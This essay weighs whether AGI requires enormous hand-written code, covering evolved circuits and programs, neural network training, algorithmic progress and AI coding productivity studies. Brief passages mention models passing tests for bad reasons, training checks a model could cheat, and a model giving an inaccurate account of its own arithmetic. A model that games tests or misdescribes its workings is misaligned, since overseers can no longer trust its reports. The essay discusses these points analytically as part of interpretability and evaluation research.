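He had also picked a problem with an unusually good test. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any sequence, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 checks are enough to prove that a sixteen-input network works. Any test of general intelligence would probably be far slower, which could make breeding hopeless. A run of 5,000 generations with 65,536 networks in each scores about 328 million candidates. If it took an hour to judge a candidate's intelligence, one machine would need 114 years to test just one million of them.

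### Code that nobody can read

The critics complain that nobody can read evolved code, nobody can extend it, and it wastes resources. Hillis's own experience supports the first complaint. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, he said he had evolved sorting programs much more efficient than any he could write. He could see every line of their code but could not explain why they sorted numbers.

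Hillis did not think this ruled out evolving an intelligence. He compared his programs to the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know each of its few hundred nerve cells and how they are connected, but still cannot explain how it works. In the Web of Stories interview, he suggested that people understand things by turning them into stories of cause and effect, and that not everything is simple enough for that. He could accept sorting programs he did not understand because a complete set of tests can stand in for an explanation, but the lack of an explanation matters more for a program that nobody can test completely.

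Kelly's book prints one of Koza's evolved formulas in full. Koza had plotted about 200 points on two intertwined spirals and wanted a formula to identify which spiral each point was on. He started with 10,000 random formulas, and while he was on holiday the computer evolved one that classified every point correctly. It is several lines long and consists mostly of sines inside other sines and conditions inside other conditions. It divides y by y twice, which always gives 1, and adds the same two constants together five times, where a person would have written the total. Evolution often added another piece to cancel out a mistake instead of removing the mistake.

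*Out of Control* calls the formula incomprehensible, but adds that Koza eventually traced its ancestors and figured out how it worked. So an expert could understand it, but only with a lot of effort, even though the spirals were an easy problem. Kelly thought almost any high school algebra student could write an elegant one-line equation for them.

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved something much harder to understand, a circuit on a chip that a computer can rewire (Thompson 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). The circuit had to output five volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and zero volts for the other. He let it use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells and gave it no clock. Many people thought the task was impossible, because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds and the tones' cycles last about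 a hundred thousand times longer.

A string of 1,800 binary digits determined the wiring of the corner of the chip. Thompson began with fifty random strings, loaded each onto the chip in turn, and played it five half-second bursts of each tone. He based the score on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. After 220 generations, the best circuit was basically copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100. He stopped at 5,000. The run took two to three weeks, but he counted it as taking no human time because he was busy with another project.

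Getting to that point had taken some work, though. Thompson's earlier experiments scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1, and they failed because the circuits got no credit for small improvements. He also had to calibrate the score so that circuits that merely passed the input through got nothing, because the population would otherwise have got stuck on them. He remarked that devising a suitable test can itself be non-trivial. Someone breeding an AGI would face this problem on a far larger scale.

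To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze the outputs of as many as he could without harming the circuit. Only 32 of the hundred had to stay active. Some of these 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. One was vital even though nothing used the result it computed. Thompson suggested that these cells might be influencing their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. An engineer therefore could not have worked out from a complete wiring diagram alone how the circuit told the tones apart.

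### Code that nobody can extend

An AGI would need years of corrections and additions, so whether people can change its code matters more than whether they can read it easily. A program that is hard to read can still be useful as long as its job stays the same. Thompson explains that engineers normally make a system easier to change by breaking it into parts, restricting how the parts interact, and doing the same again at each level. He deliberately imposed none of this on his circuit, so evolution was free to use every physical property of the chip, but it left no parts that an engineer could change separately.

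He suspected that the circuit might depend on the exact piece of silicon on which it had evolved, so he moved it to a different region of the same chip. Its score fell by about 7%. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the population had experienced during evolution, but when he warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the tones.

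The circuit therefore worked less well elsewhere but was far from useless, and Thompson could repair it without understanding it. In the new region, another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. At fifty circuits a generation and five seconds a circuit, that is about seven hours of machine time. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit would have to work on all of them to score well.

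Further evolution can adapt a program to new conditions if the old test still measures success. It helps less when people want the program to do something new. To add a third tone, Thompson would have needed a new test and perhaps a fresh run, because he could not attach a new part and leave the existing ones alone.

Longer runs do not seem to produce reusable parts either. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) bred programs for up to 100,000 generations on the 6-multiplexer problem, in which a program must use two of its six inputs to choose which of the other four to copy to the output. He reports that the runs appeared not to evolve building blocks. Users can impose some structure, for example by letting programs define subroutines, but then people are again doing part of the design.

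### Code that grows without improving

Some of Langdon's programs had more than a hundred million nodes, meaning individual operations and inputs. A person can write the 6-multiplexer as three if-then-else choices, so bloat can waste a lot of memory and computing power.

Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, studied code growth in evolved programs that steer an artificial ant along a trail. They compared runs with and without selection for fitness and concluded that selection causes the growth. They argue that, after a while, the search rarely finds a better program and mostly finds new ones that do as well as the existing ones. A solution usually has many more long versions than short ones, so a search with no preference for length will tend to find longer and longer versions.

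The number of versions rises quickly with length. In the spreadsheet-sized example above, with the building blocks x, 1, +, − and ×, there are 6 ways to write 2x + 1 in five symbols and 58 ways in seven, counting different orders and groupings separately. Selection matters because it discards the many children that do worse than their parents, leaving mostly those that do equally well. Without selection, little would make programs grow, since ordinary crossover removes as much code as it inserts on average.

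This explanation also fits Langdon's very long runs. For tens or even hundreds of generations at a time, all the programs in the population behaved identically, so selection had no differences to act on. His results suggest that bloat has a limit.

Users can also discourage bloat by penalising length. Suppose each symbol in the example adds 0.1 to a program's error. The five-symbol solution then scores 0.5 and the nine-symbol version 0.9, so the shorter one wins. But with a penalty of 2 per symbol, the correct program scores 10 and loses to x + x, which is wrong but shorter and scores 9. According to *Out of Control*, Koza found that penalising length from the start gave him simple programs that worked poorly, and he had some evidence that it was better to find a working program first and shorten it afterwards. He wasn't very worried about length, and called the preference for short solutions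 a "human esthetic".

Bloat can even reverse when length is a natural disadvantage. In Tierra, a computer world where programs copy themselves and compete for processor time, longer programs take longer to copy. *Evolving Parallel Computation* reports that descendants of an eighty-byte program shrank to as few as twenty-two bytes.

Thompson's circuit was very small, though far harder to understand than Koza's formula. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, but he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. He also suggested a possible reason why the circuit had so few working cells. Evolution of this kind tends to favour designs that most mutations do not harm. Because his circuits could not grow beyond a hundred cells, relying on fewer of them was one way to make more mutations harmless. In genetic programming, where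 programs can grow, adding useless code has the same effect. The same pressure can therefore produce either compact or bloated designs, and neither is easy to read.

Waste is the weakest of the three reasons to reject evolved code in general. Hillis's best network was only one comparison longer than the best human design, and users who care about size or speed can include either in the score. The difficulty of extending evolved code is a stronger reason, at least for code produced by random changes.

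### Starting from readable code

Some newer systems, including Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, replace random mutation with a language model. People supply a test and a working program in an ordinary programming language. The model suggests an edit to the program, and the computer scores the result and keeps the better versions to edit further. Defenders of evolved code can reply that the search now starts from code that people can read, and that the model learned to edit from examples that people wrote.

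Such a program can have named parts from the start, which makes it easier to extend than Thompson's circuit. A model can also suggest several changes at once that only work together, and so might cross a valley that would trap Lanier's hiker. The code may still become unreadable after thousands of edits, because a test that measures only speed or accuracy doesn't reward clarity. People can ask the model for clear code or add a penalty for length, but they still have to supply a test that runs quickly and rewards small improvements.

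## The case that learning removes most of the programming

The critics wrote mainly about hand-written and evolved programs. The AI systems now closest to AGI are neural networks. Programmers write a learning procedure, and training sets the network's weights. If AGI can be built the same way, people won't have to write most of it.

### The Bitter Lesson and Software 2.0

The best-known statement of this reply is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), reviewed seventy years of AI research and argued that general methods that use ever more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge.

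His first example was chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers stopped choosing edges and other shapes for programs to look for, and let networks learn what to look for.

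Each time, according to Sutton, building in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researcher, but progress then levelled off and a method based on search or learning overtook this approach. He attributed this to researchers planning as if they would always have the same amount of computation, when far more would become available soon after a typical project ended.

Sutton also called the contents of minds "irredeemably complex". Allen and Greaves could have agreed, but Sutton drew the opposite conclusion from theirs. He argued that because the complexity is endless, people should stop trying to write it down and instead build in only the "meta-methods" that can find it, much as Turing hoped to do with his child machine.

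Sutton's examples support him well, but they all come from fields where success is easy to score, which is not true of general intelligence. People also still build some things in. Sutton himself says that modern vision networks keep convolution, which means applying the same small detector at every position in an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (not the Fred Brooks of *No Silver Bullet*) replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019), stressing that people designed this feature. That is a fair correction to the idea that learning does everything, but convolution takes very few lines of code, so it gives little support to the claim that people must write a huge program.

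Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, had made a similar argument from a programmer's point of view in his 2017 essay "Software 2.0". According to Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), notes on a lecture he gave, Software 1.0 consists of explicit instructions that a programmer writes. In Software 2.0, an automatic search finds the program, which is in a far less human-friendly language, such as the weights of a neural network. The search works because it covers only programs that can change smoothly. A slightly different weight usually gives a slightly different output, so the search can use calculus to find a better one. That is the main advantage over evolving ordinary code, where a small change often breaks the program.

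According to the notes, if the search does most of the coding, some people label data and others maintain the ordinary software for storing and inspecting it. Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, the abstract of another of his talks, similarly describes developers moving from designing algorithms to curating large, varied and clean datasets. Tesla, for example, replaced rules written in C++ with vision networks, according to *Karpathy* (Trencseni, 2025), which summarizes a later talk.

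Learning also avoids some of Fred Brooks's essential difficulty, the work of specifying what a program should do. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but almost anybody can label photographs of pedestrians, and those examples replace the specification. Training a language model takes even less labelling, because the next word in text that people have already written serves as the right answer.

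### How much code people write

Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) shows how short a learning procedure can be. It is a single 200-line Python file, with no outside libraries, that trains a tiny language model on a list of people's names and then makes up new ones. The table gives the number of lines in each part of the code, excluding blank lines, comments, progress messages and a little setup.

| Part | What it does | Lines |
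|---|---|---|
| Data loading | Fetches the names and shuffles them | 6 |
| Tokeniser | Turns characters into numbers | 3 |
| Gradient calculator | Works out how changing each weight would change the error | 38 |
| Model | Uses the weights to predict the next character | 59 |
| Loss | Measures the error | 5 |
| Optimiser | Adjusts the weights | 11 |
| Training loop | Feeds in one name at a time, 1,000 times | 10 |
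| Generation | Makes up 20 names | 13 |

Suppose the next name is "emma". The tokeniser numbers the letters from 0 to 25 and uses 26 to mark the start and end of a name, so "emma" becomes 26, 4, 12, 12, 0, 26. The model has to predict each number from the ones before it. Its weights start as small random numbers, so at first it gives each of the 27 possibilities a probability of about 1/27.

The loss for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The loss is about 3.3 when p is 1/27, 0.69 when p is 1/2, and 0 when p is 1. The program averages the loss over the name. The gradient calculator works back through every addition and multiplication that led to the loss, and finds which way to move each weight to reduce the loss. This is the same calculation as in the example with w, but for 4,192 weights at once. The optimiser then moves the weights,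 using a running average of recent gradients so that one odd name doesn't move them too far.

Nothing in the model or the training loop is specific to spelling or names. The same procedure learns other patterns from other data. Readers have adapted the code to generate emoji stories and guitar melodies, though the person who made the melodies says they sound weird.

A usable chatbot takes more code. Karpathy's earlier project nanochat (2025) has around 8,000 lines, according to Willison's *nanochat* (2025). Most are in Python, and they use PyTorch, a large library for training neural networks. The code covers every major stage of making a chatbot: training a tokeniser that splits text into common chunks, training the model on general text and then on conversations, testing it, running it, and providing a web page for talking to it. Willison says that about $100 of rented computing is enough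 to train a model that can hold a conversation.

The resulting model is not very capable. The model from one sample run of just under four hours scored 31.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%, and solved 8.5% of a set of short programming problems. Fortune (2025) reports that Karpathy compared models of this kind to "very young children". But he said that a model trained for $1,000 instead of $100 is much more coherent and can solve simple mathematical and coding problems. This improvement doesn't require a cleverer program. According to the *nanochat* project page, the user can train a series of larger models by changing one setting, the number of layers in the network.

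The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion weights, about fifty million for every line of nanochat. Meta's training software is certainly much longer than nanochat, but even if it were a hundred times as long, there would be half a million weights per line. At two bytes each, the weights come to about 6.5 trillion binary digits, 6,500 times what Turing thought the imitation game needed. His sixty workers would take nearly 300,000 years to write out the weights, and about six weeks to write out nanochat's roughly 334,000 characters.

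### What the short program leaves out

Karpathy wrote at the top of microgpt that the file is the complete algorithm and "Everything else is just efficiency." A sceptic could answer that most of the work is in making the program efficient. A reader, chanjoongx, reported on Karpathy's page that a rewrite using a standard numerical library, with the calculus worked out by hand, ran about 250 times faster than the original, taking 0.15 milliseconds to learn from one name.

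Training on a typical name takes about 176,000 operations, by the usual rule of about six per weight per character, so microgpt performs about five million operations a second. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.3 × 10²² operations as the training budget of a notable 2023 model. At microgpt's speed, that many operations would take almost ninety million years.

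To finish training in months, developers divide the work among thousands of chips. This requires software that splits up the model, moves numbers between chips, saves progress, and recovers from failures. Meta reported in 2024 that, during 54 days of training its 405-billion-weight model on about 16,000 chips, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, roughly once every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of the stops. Software handled nearly all the stops automatically, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. This favours Kurzweil more than Lanier, since the software recovered from frequent failures, but engineers had to write the recovery system first.

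Training can also go wrong without stopping, and such mistakes do less damage than a crash but can be harder to notice. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published formulas for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, and the formulas allotted too little to data. Gundlach and colleagues explain that later studies traced the error to the small size of the test models, to leaving out some of the weights, and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Researchers at DeepMind published better formulas in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 budgets, switching to them reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. A developer who followed the old formulas would still have got a working model, but a worse one than the same money could have bought.

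People also have to supply the data and the tests. Collecting this much text takes programs that download it, remove duplicates and filter out rubbish. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. In the nanochat run, a short round of this training raised the score on school-level word problems from 4.6% to 7.6%. For longer tasks, someone has to build an environment for the model to act in and a check that the model can't easily cheat. Thompson had the same trouble devising a score for his circuits.

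The sceptics are right that 200 lines, or even 8,000, greatly understate the work. nanochat relies on so many outside packages that the file recording their exact versions is about 2,000 lines long. The leading companies don't publish the size of their training software, so outsiders don't know how much they have written. But the job would have to be enormous for the first premise to hold. If it took ten million lines and a programmer finished 5,000 a year, that would be 2,000 person-years, which is less than the 3,000 Turing allowed for and well within the means of a large company. Much of the code, including PyTorch and the software that runs data centres, already exists and serves many other purposes.

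A stronger objection than the number of lines is that, although existing learning procedures are short, the one AGI needs may be long or still unknown. Kurzweil's genome argument had the same weakness. If today's methods lack something essential, people or machines will have to discover it, and the delay will depend on how fast they come up with ideas and test them rather than on how fast they write code.

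### Weights that nobody can read

Trained weights are even harder to read than evolved code. Each piece of Koza's spiral formula was at least a recognisable operation, whereas a large model's weights are a long list of numbers. The operations that use them are simple and visible, and microgpt uses the same kinds of operation as much larger models of its type. But each weight affects the response to many different inputs, and its effect depends on the other weights, so a reader can learn almost nothing from a single weight.

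This hasn't stopped the systems from improving. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. GPT-4, from March 2023, gets 1.60 on that scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 2.65. They found that the best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, and that the pace had nearly doubled from around April 2024. Developers achieved this mostly by changing the training procedure, the data and the amount of computation, then training again and checking the scores, which didn't require them to understand the old weights.

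Nor do unreadable weights have to stay as they are. nanochat's training on conversations starts from the weights that it learned from general text, and no programmer has to find the right ones to alter. An engineer could not bolt a third tone onto Thompson's circuit, but a developer can add abilities to a language model by giving it more examples. (The new training may damage something the model could do before, which is one reason to keep testing it.)

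Large language models show that people can make progress with systems they cannot read, so the critics' fourth premise fails as a claim about capability. The critics could still be right that people need to read a system to trust it. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, and a model might pass them all for bad reasons. If it then does something dangerous, more training might remove the cause or only hide it.

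Interpretability researchers are trying to recover readable explanations from weights. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how researchers at Anthropic followed some of the steps inside a Claude model. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model had picked "rabbit" as a likely rhyme before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". This makes their explanation stronger than a merely plausible one, because they changed the supposed cause and the effect changed too.

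When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated roughly how large the answer should be, while another worked out the last digit exactly. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. People therefore can't rely on a model's own account of what it does, which makes an independent way of reading the network more valuable.

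Anthropic acknowledged that, even on short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of what the model computed, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Finding one mechanism in one response is also far easier than showing that a harmful mechanism is absent from every response.

### How fast the learning procedure improves

If people write mostly learning procedures, the most important growth rate is how fast those procedures improve. Researchers usually measure this by how much less computation a new model needs to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency improved sixfold in a year, for example, a developer could match last year's model with a sixth of the computation.

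Ho and colleagues estimated this rate from their capability scale with the equation

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is the benefit of extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms (which here includes the quality of the data). They first found k by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama families, where Meta had used the same recipe throughout. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for each of the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in computation is

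exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate depends heavily on k. If extra computation helps less, better algorithms must account for more of the progress. The first Llama family gives a fivefold gain a year and the second gives fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 (no gain) to 50. A second method, which tracks the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, gives about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

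A sixfold yearly gain means a doubling about every four and a half months, compared with the six years that Kurzweil gave for programming. However, Kurzweil was estimating how much programmers produce, while Ho and colleagues measured how much computation researchers' ideas save. Several thousand researchers might work very hard to find each year's improvements, but a developer who wants a more capable system benefits from the saving, however many lines of code it took.

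As a rough check, the nanochat project page puts the cost of training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 at about $43,000 in 2019 and about $48 now with nanochat. The cost fell about 900-fold in roughly seven years, or about 2.6-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for part of that, so the gain from better algorithms and data must have been less than 2.6-fold a year, at least for a model this small.

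Small models may have gained less than large ones. A 2024 study had estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, replaced its improvements one at a time with the older versions, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most improvements cut computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, but together the improvements cut computation by a factor of only 7.9, because their effects partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances from other studies for better data, better tokenisers and a design that uses only part of the network at a time, the total was a factor of about 76.

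They then compared modern models with an older kind of network, the LSTM, at several sizes. The modern kind is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which all the leading language models now use. Its advantage grew with the amount of computation. In one comparison it was about eight times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend to a 2023 budget gave 352. The rest is multiplication:

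- 352 from switching to transformers
- × 3.7 from the better balance between model size and data
- × 2.6 from all the changes that help equally at any size
- = about 3,400 (Gundlach and colleagues give 3,360)

That still leaves a roughly 6.5-fold gap to the earlier estimate of 22,000. Two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both bring much larger gains when far more computing power is available. For a small training run, the estimated total gain is perhaps twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain credited to hardware over ten years.

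The extrapolation is long, since their largest network had 29 million weights, and slightly better settings for the LSTM at large sizes could shrink the gap between the two. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale, and assumed for simplicity that they don't.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the progress credited to software came from progress in hardware. That fits Sutton's lesson, since the transformer succeeded by making better use of more computation. It also reverses the failure Vinge imagined, in which bad software held back hardware. A shortage of chips would instead slow the software, and researchers might even overlook good ideas because they look unimpressive on small computers.

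*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and illustrates it with an extreme case, in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and doubling A changes nothing. Doubling T raises capability to 400. In such a world, no amount of clever programming could make up for missing chips. But the appendix that sets out this model also suggests a less discouraging reason for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they kept getting larger computers. If their computers had stopped growing, they might have looked for improvements that work at any size.

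## How fast programming capacity is growing

Even if the learning procedure for AGI is short, people still have to build the tests, the training environments and the software that runs the procedure on thousands of chips. The argument's third premise, that programming capacity grows slowly, therefore still matters. The main reason to doubt it is coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human direction.

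Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. He said people would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, but he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually. Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, told MIT Sloan in September 2026 that developers already say they can do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". If the whole job sped up that much, and not just writing code, a shortage of programmers would hardly limit anyone.

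### Output before AI

Fred Brooks reported in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that programmers on IBM's OS/360 operating system produced about 600 to 800 instructions per person-year for its control programs and 2,000 to 3,000 for its compilers. Turing's thirty instructions a day would come to about 11,000 a year, more than three times Brooks's highest figure. But Turing assumed that no work would be thrown away, whereas Brooks's figures include time spent planning and testing.

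Brooks also cited data from Multics, another large project, where programmers wrote about 1,200 lines a year in a high-level language. Programmers using numerical instructions wrote about as many a year, but each line in the high-level language did more. He concluded that a suitable language could make a programmer up to five times as productive.

Later languages brought smaller gains. *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (Prechelt, 2000) compared 80 programs that different people had written to the same specification, for converting telephone numbers into words. People using the scripting languages Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl took at most half as much time as people using C, C++ or Java, and their programs were about half as long. Programmers wrote roughly the same number of lines per hour in every language.

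This comparison was imperfect because students wrote the Java programs, while volunteers from internet discussion groups wrote the scripts and reported their own hours. Prechelt also found that programmers using the same language often differed more from one another than the languages did. Still, the result gives a rough idea of the pace. C dates from 1972 and Python from 1991, so a twofold gain between them is one doubling in nineteen years. Kurzweil's doubling time of six years was much shorter, but he also counted reusable code, which a small self-contained exercise hardly tests.

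### Trials with and without AI

Early AI coding tools suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials of such a tool, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers given the tool completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and less experienced developers gained more. At Kurzweil's rate, a 26% gain would take two years.

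AI tools slowed experienced developers down in a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer, with a wide uncertainty range of about 2% to 39%. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor running Claude models.

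The developers did not notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had sped them up by 20%. This casts doubt on any productivity claim based on programmers' own estimates of their speedup, including what developers told Demirer. The slowdown itself is less general, because these developers knew their code extremely well and used tools that predate most of the recent progress in coding agents.

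METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no change, but METR thought the true speedup was probably larger because of a selection problem. Some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

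Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts one of them to two hours and doesn't help with the other, reducing the total by 40%, from twenty hours to twelve. If the developer withholds the task that AI makes easy, the experimenters see only the other one and measure no gain. Some participants also ran several agents at once while doing other things, which made it hard to tell how much time they had spent on each task. METR decided to redesign the experiment because the results were no longer reliable.

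### A company that set out to double its output

Researchers can instead observe developers who choose when to use AI. This avoids the refusals but makes cause and effect harder to separate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to a program, usually merged after a colleague has reviewed it.

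The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. This combines a jump of about 12% when a developer first used AI with a larger gain as the developer used it more.

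Even the estimate of 1.46 is uncertain, because developers who were already productive might use AI more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also treat their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, had many new projects and set no limit on spending. Its bill for one of the tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

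The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, so developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured how useful the extra changes were.

The results also help explain METR's slowdown. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older code, and the 12% increase could have been due to chance. This fits Lanier's complaint about legacy code. An AGI project might be able to start with new code, but that code would soon age too.

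### From code to finished software

Making coding faster cannot help much if coding is a small part of the job. In *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026), the web developer James Bennett applies Brooks's argument about essential difficulty to AI. He cites Brooks's rule that coding takes about a sixth of the time on a software project, so even instant coding would raise output by only about 20%. He also quotes the head of the software company Tailscale, who imagined AI writing a change in three minutes instead of thirty, while a colleague still takes five hours to review it. The total time would fall from 330 minutes to 303, a saving of 8%.

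The gain at He and colleagues' company was larger than Bennett's limit of 1.2. Their measure may exaggerate it, but another explanation is that coding agents also run tests and fix what fails. Brooks's rule gives testing half of the time. If agents did all of the coding and testing, which together make up two thirds of the work, the limit would be three. Bennett's limit therefore applies to a tool that only writes code, and it rises as agents take over other stages.

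Work piled up at the review stage. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Managers turned to automated review, which expanded from 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

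*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the gain at each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about as active a year earlier, before secret use of AI could affect the comparison. It compared how much their activity had changed 21 to 30 weeks after the adoption date. The table gives the average increase from autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version that the developer publishes for others to use.

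| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | Total with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none | 1.3 times |

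With all three kinds of tool, commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Independent agents add nothing to the last row because they could not publish releases. Among people who adopted supervised agents, releases rose by 29% for those who chose Claude Code, but hardly at all for those who chose the comparable tools from GitHub and OpenAI.

Early adopters tend to be in a busy period, which could make any tool seem to increase output. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers, was associated with a 23% increase, far below the 109% for supervised agents.

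To explain the shrinkage, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a mixture of what the previous stage produced and new effort, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This measures how well one ingredient can replace the other: zero would mean that developers always need them in fixed proportions, and a very high number would mean that either will do. At 0.25, when AI multiplies the code entering a stage by A and people's effort stays the same, the stage's output rises by a factor of

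[θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3),

where θ is the weight of code in that stage. If θ is a half, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by 17 raises it by 26%, and an unlimited supply of code does practically no better. Most of the gain comes from the first doubling, after which developers have more code than they can use. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula turns into the one behind Brooks's ceiling, and the limit would be a doubling.

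The model holds people's effort at the later stages fixed, which is too pessimistic. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, and companies can hire reviewers. Companies can also automate review, as He and colleagues' company did. Lines of code also overstate AI's output, since AI often writes several lines where a person would write one. The 17.3 figure may therefore be inflated, which would account for some of the fall to 1.3.

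Demirer and colleagues also looked at Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome extension store, and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, quickly in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share of them found almost no users. The apps might be poor, or people might need time to discover them. Finding users matters less for AGI than the earlier stages do, because a laboratory's training software needs no customers. But somebody still has to decide what to build, fit it into the existing system and check that it works.

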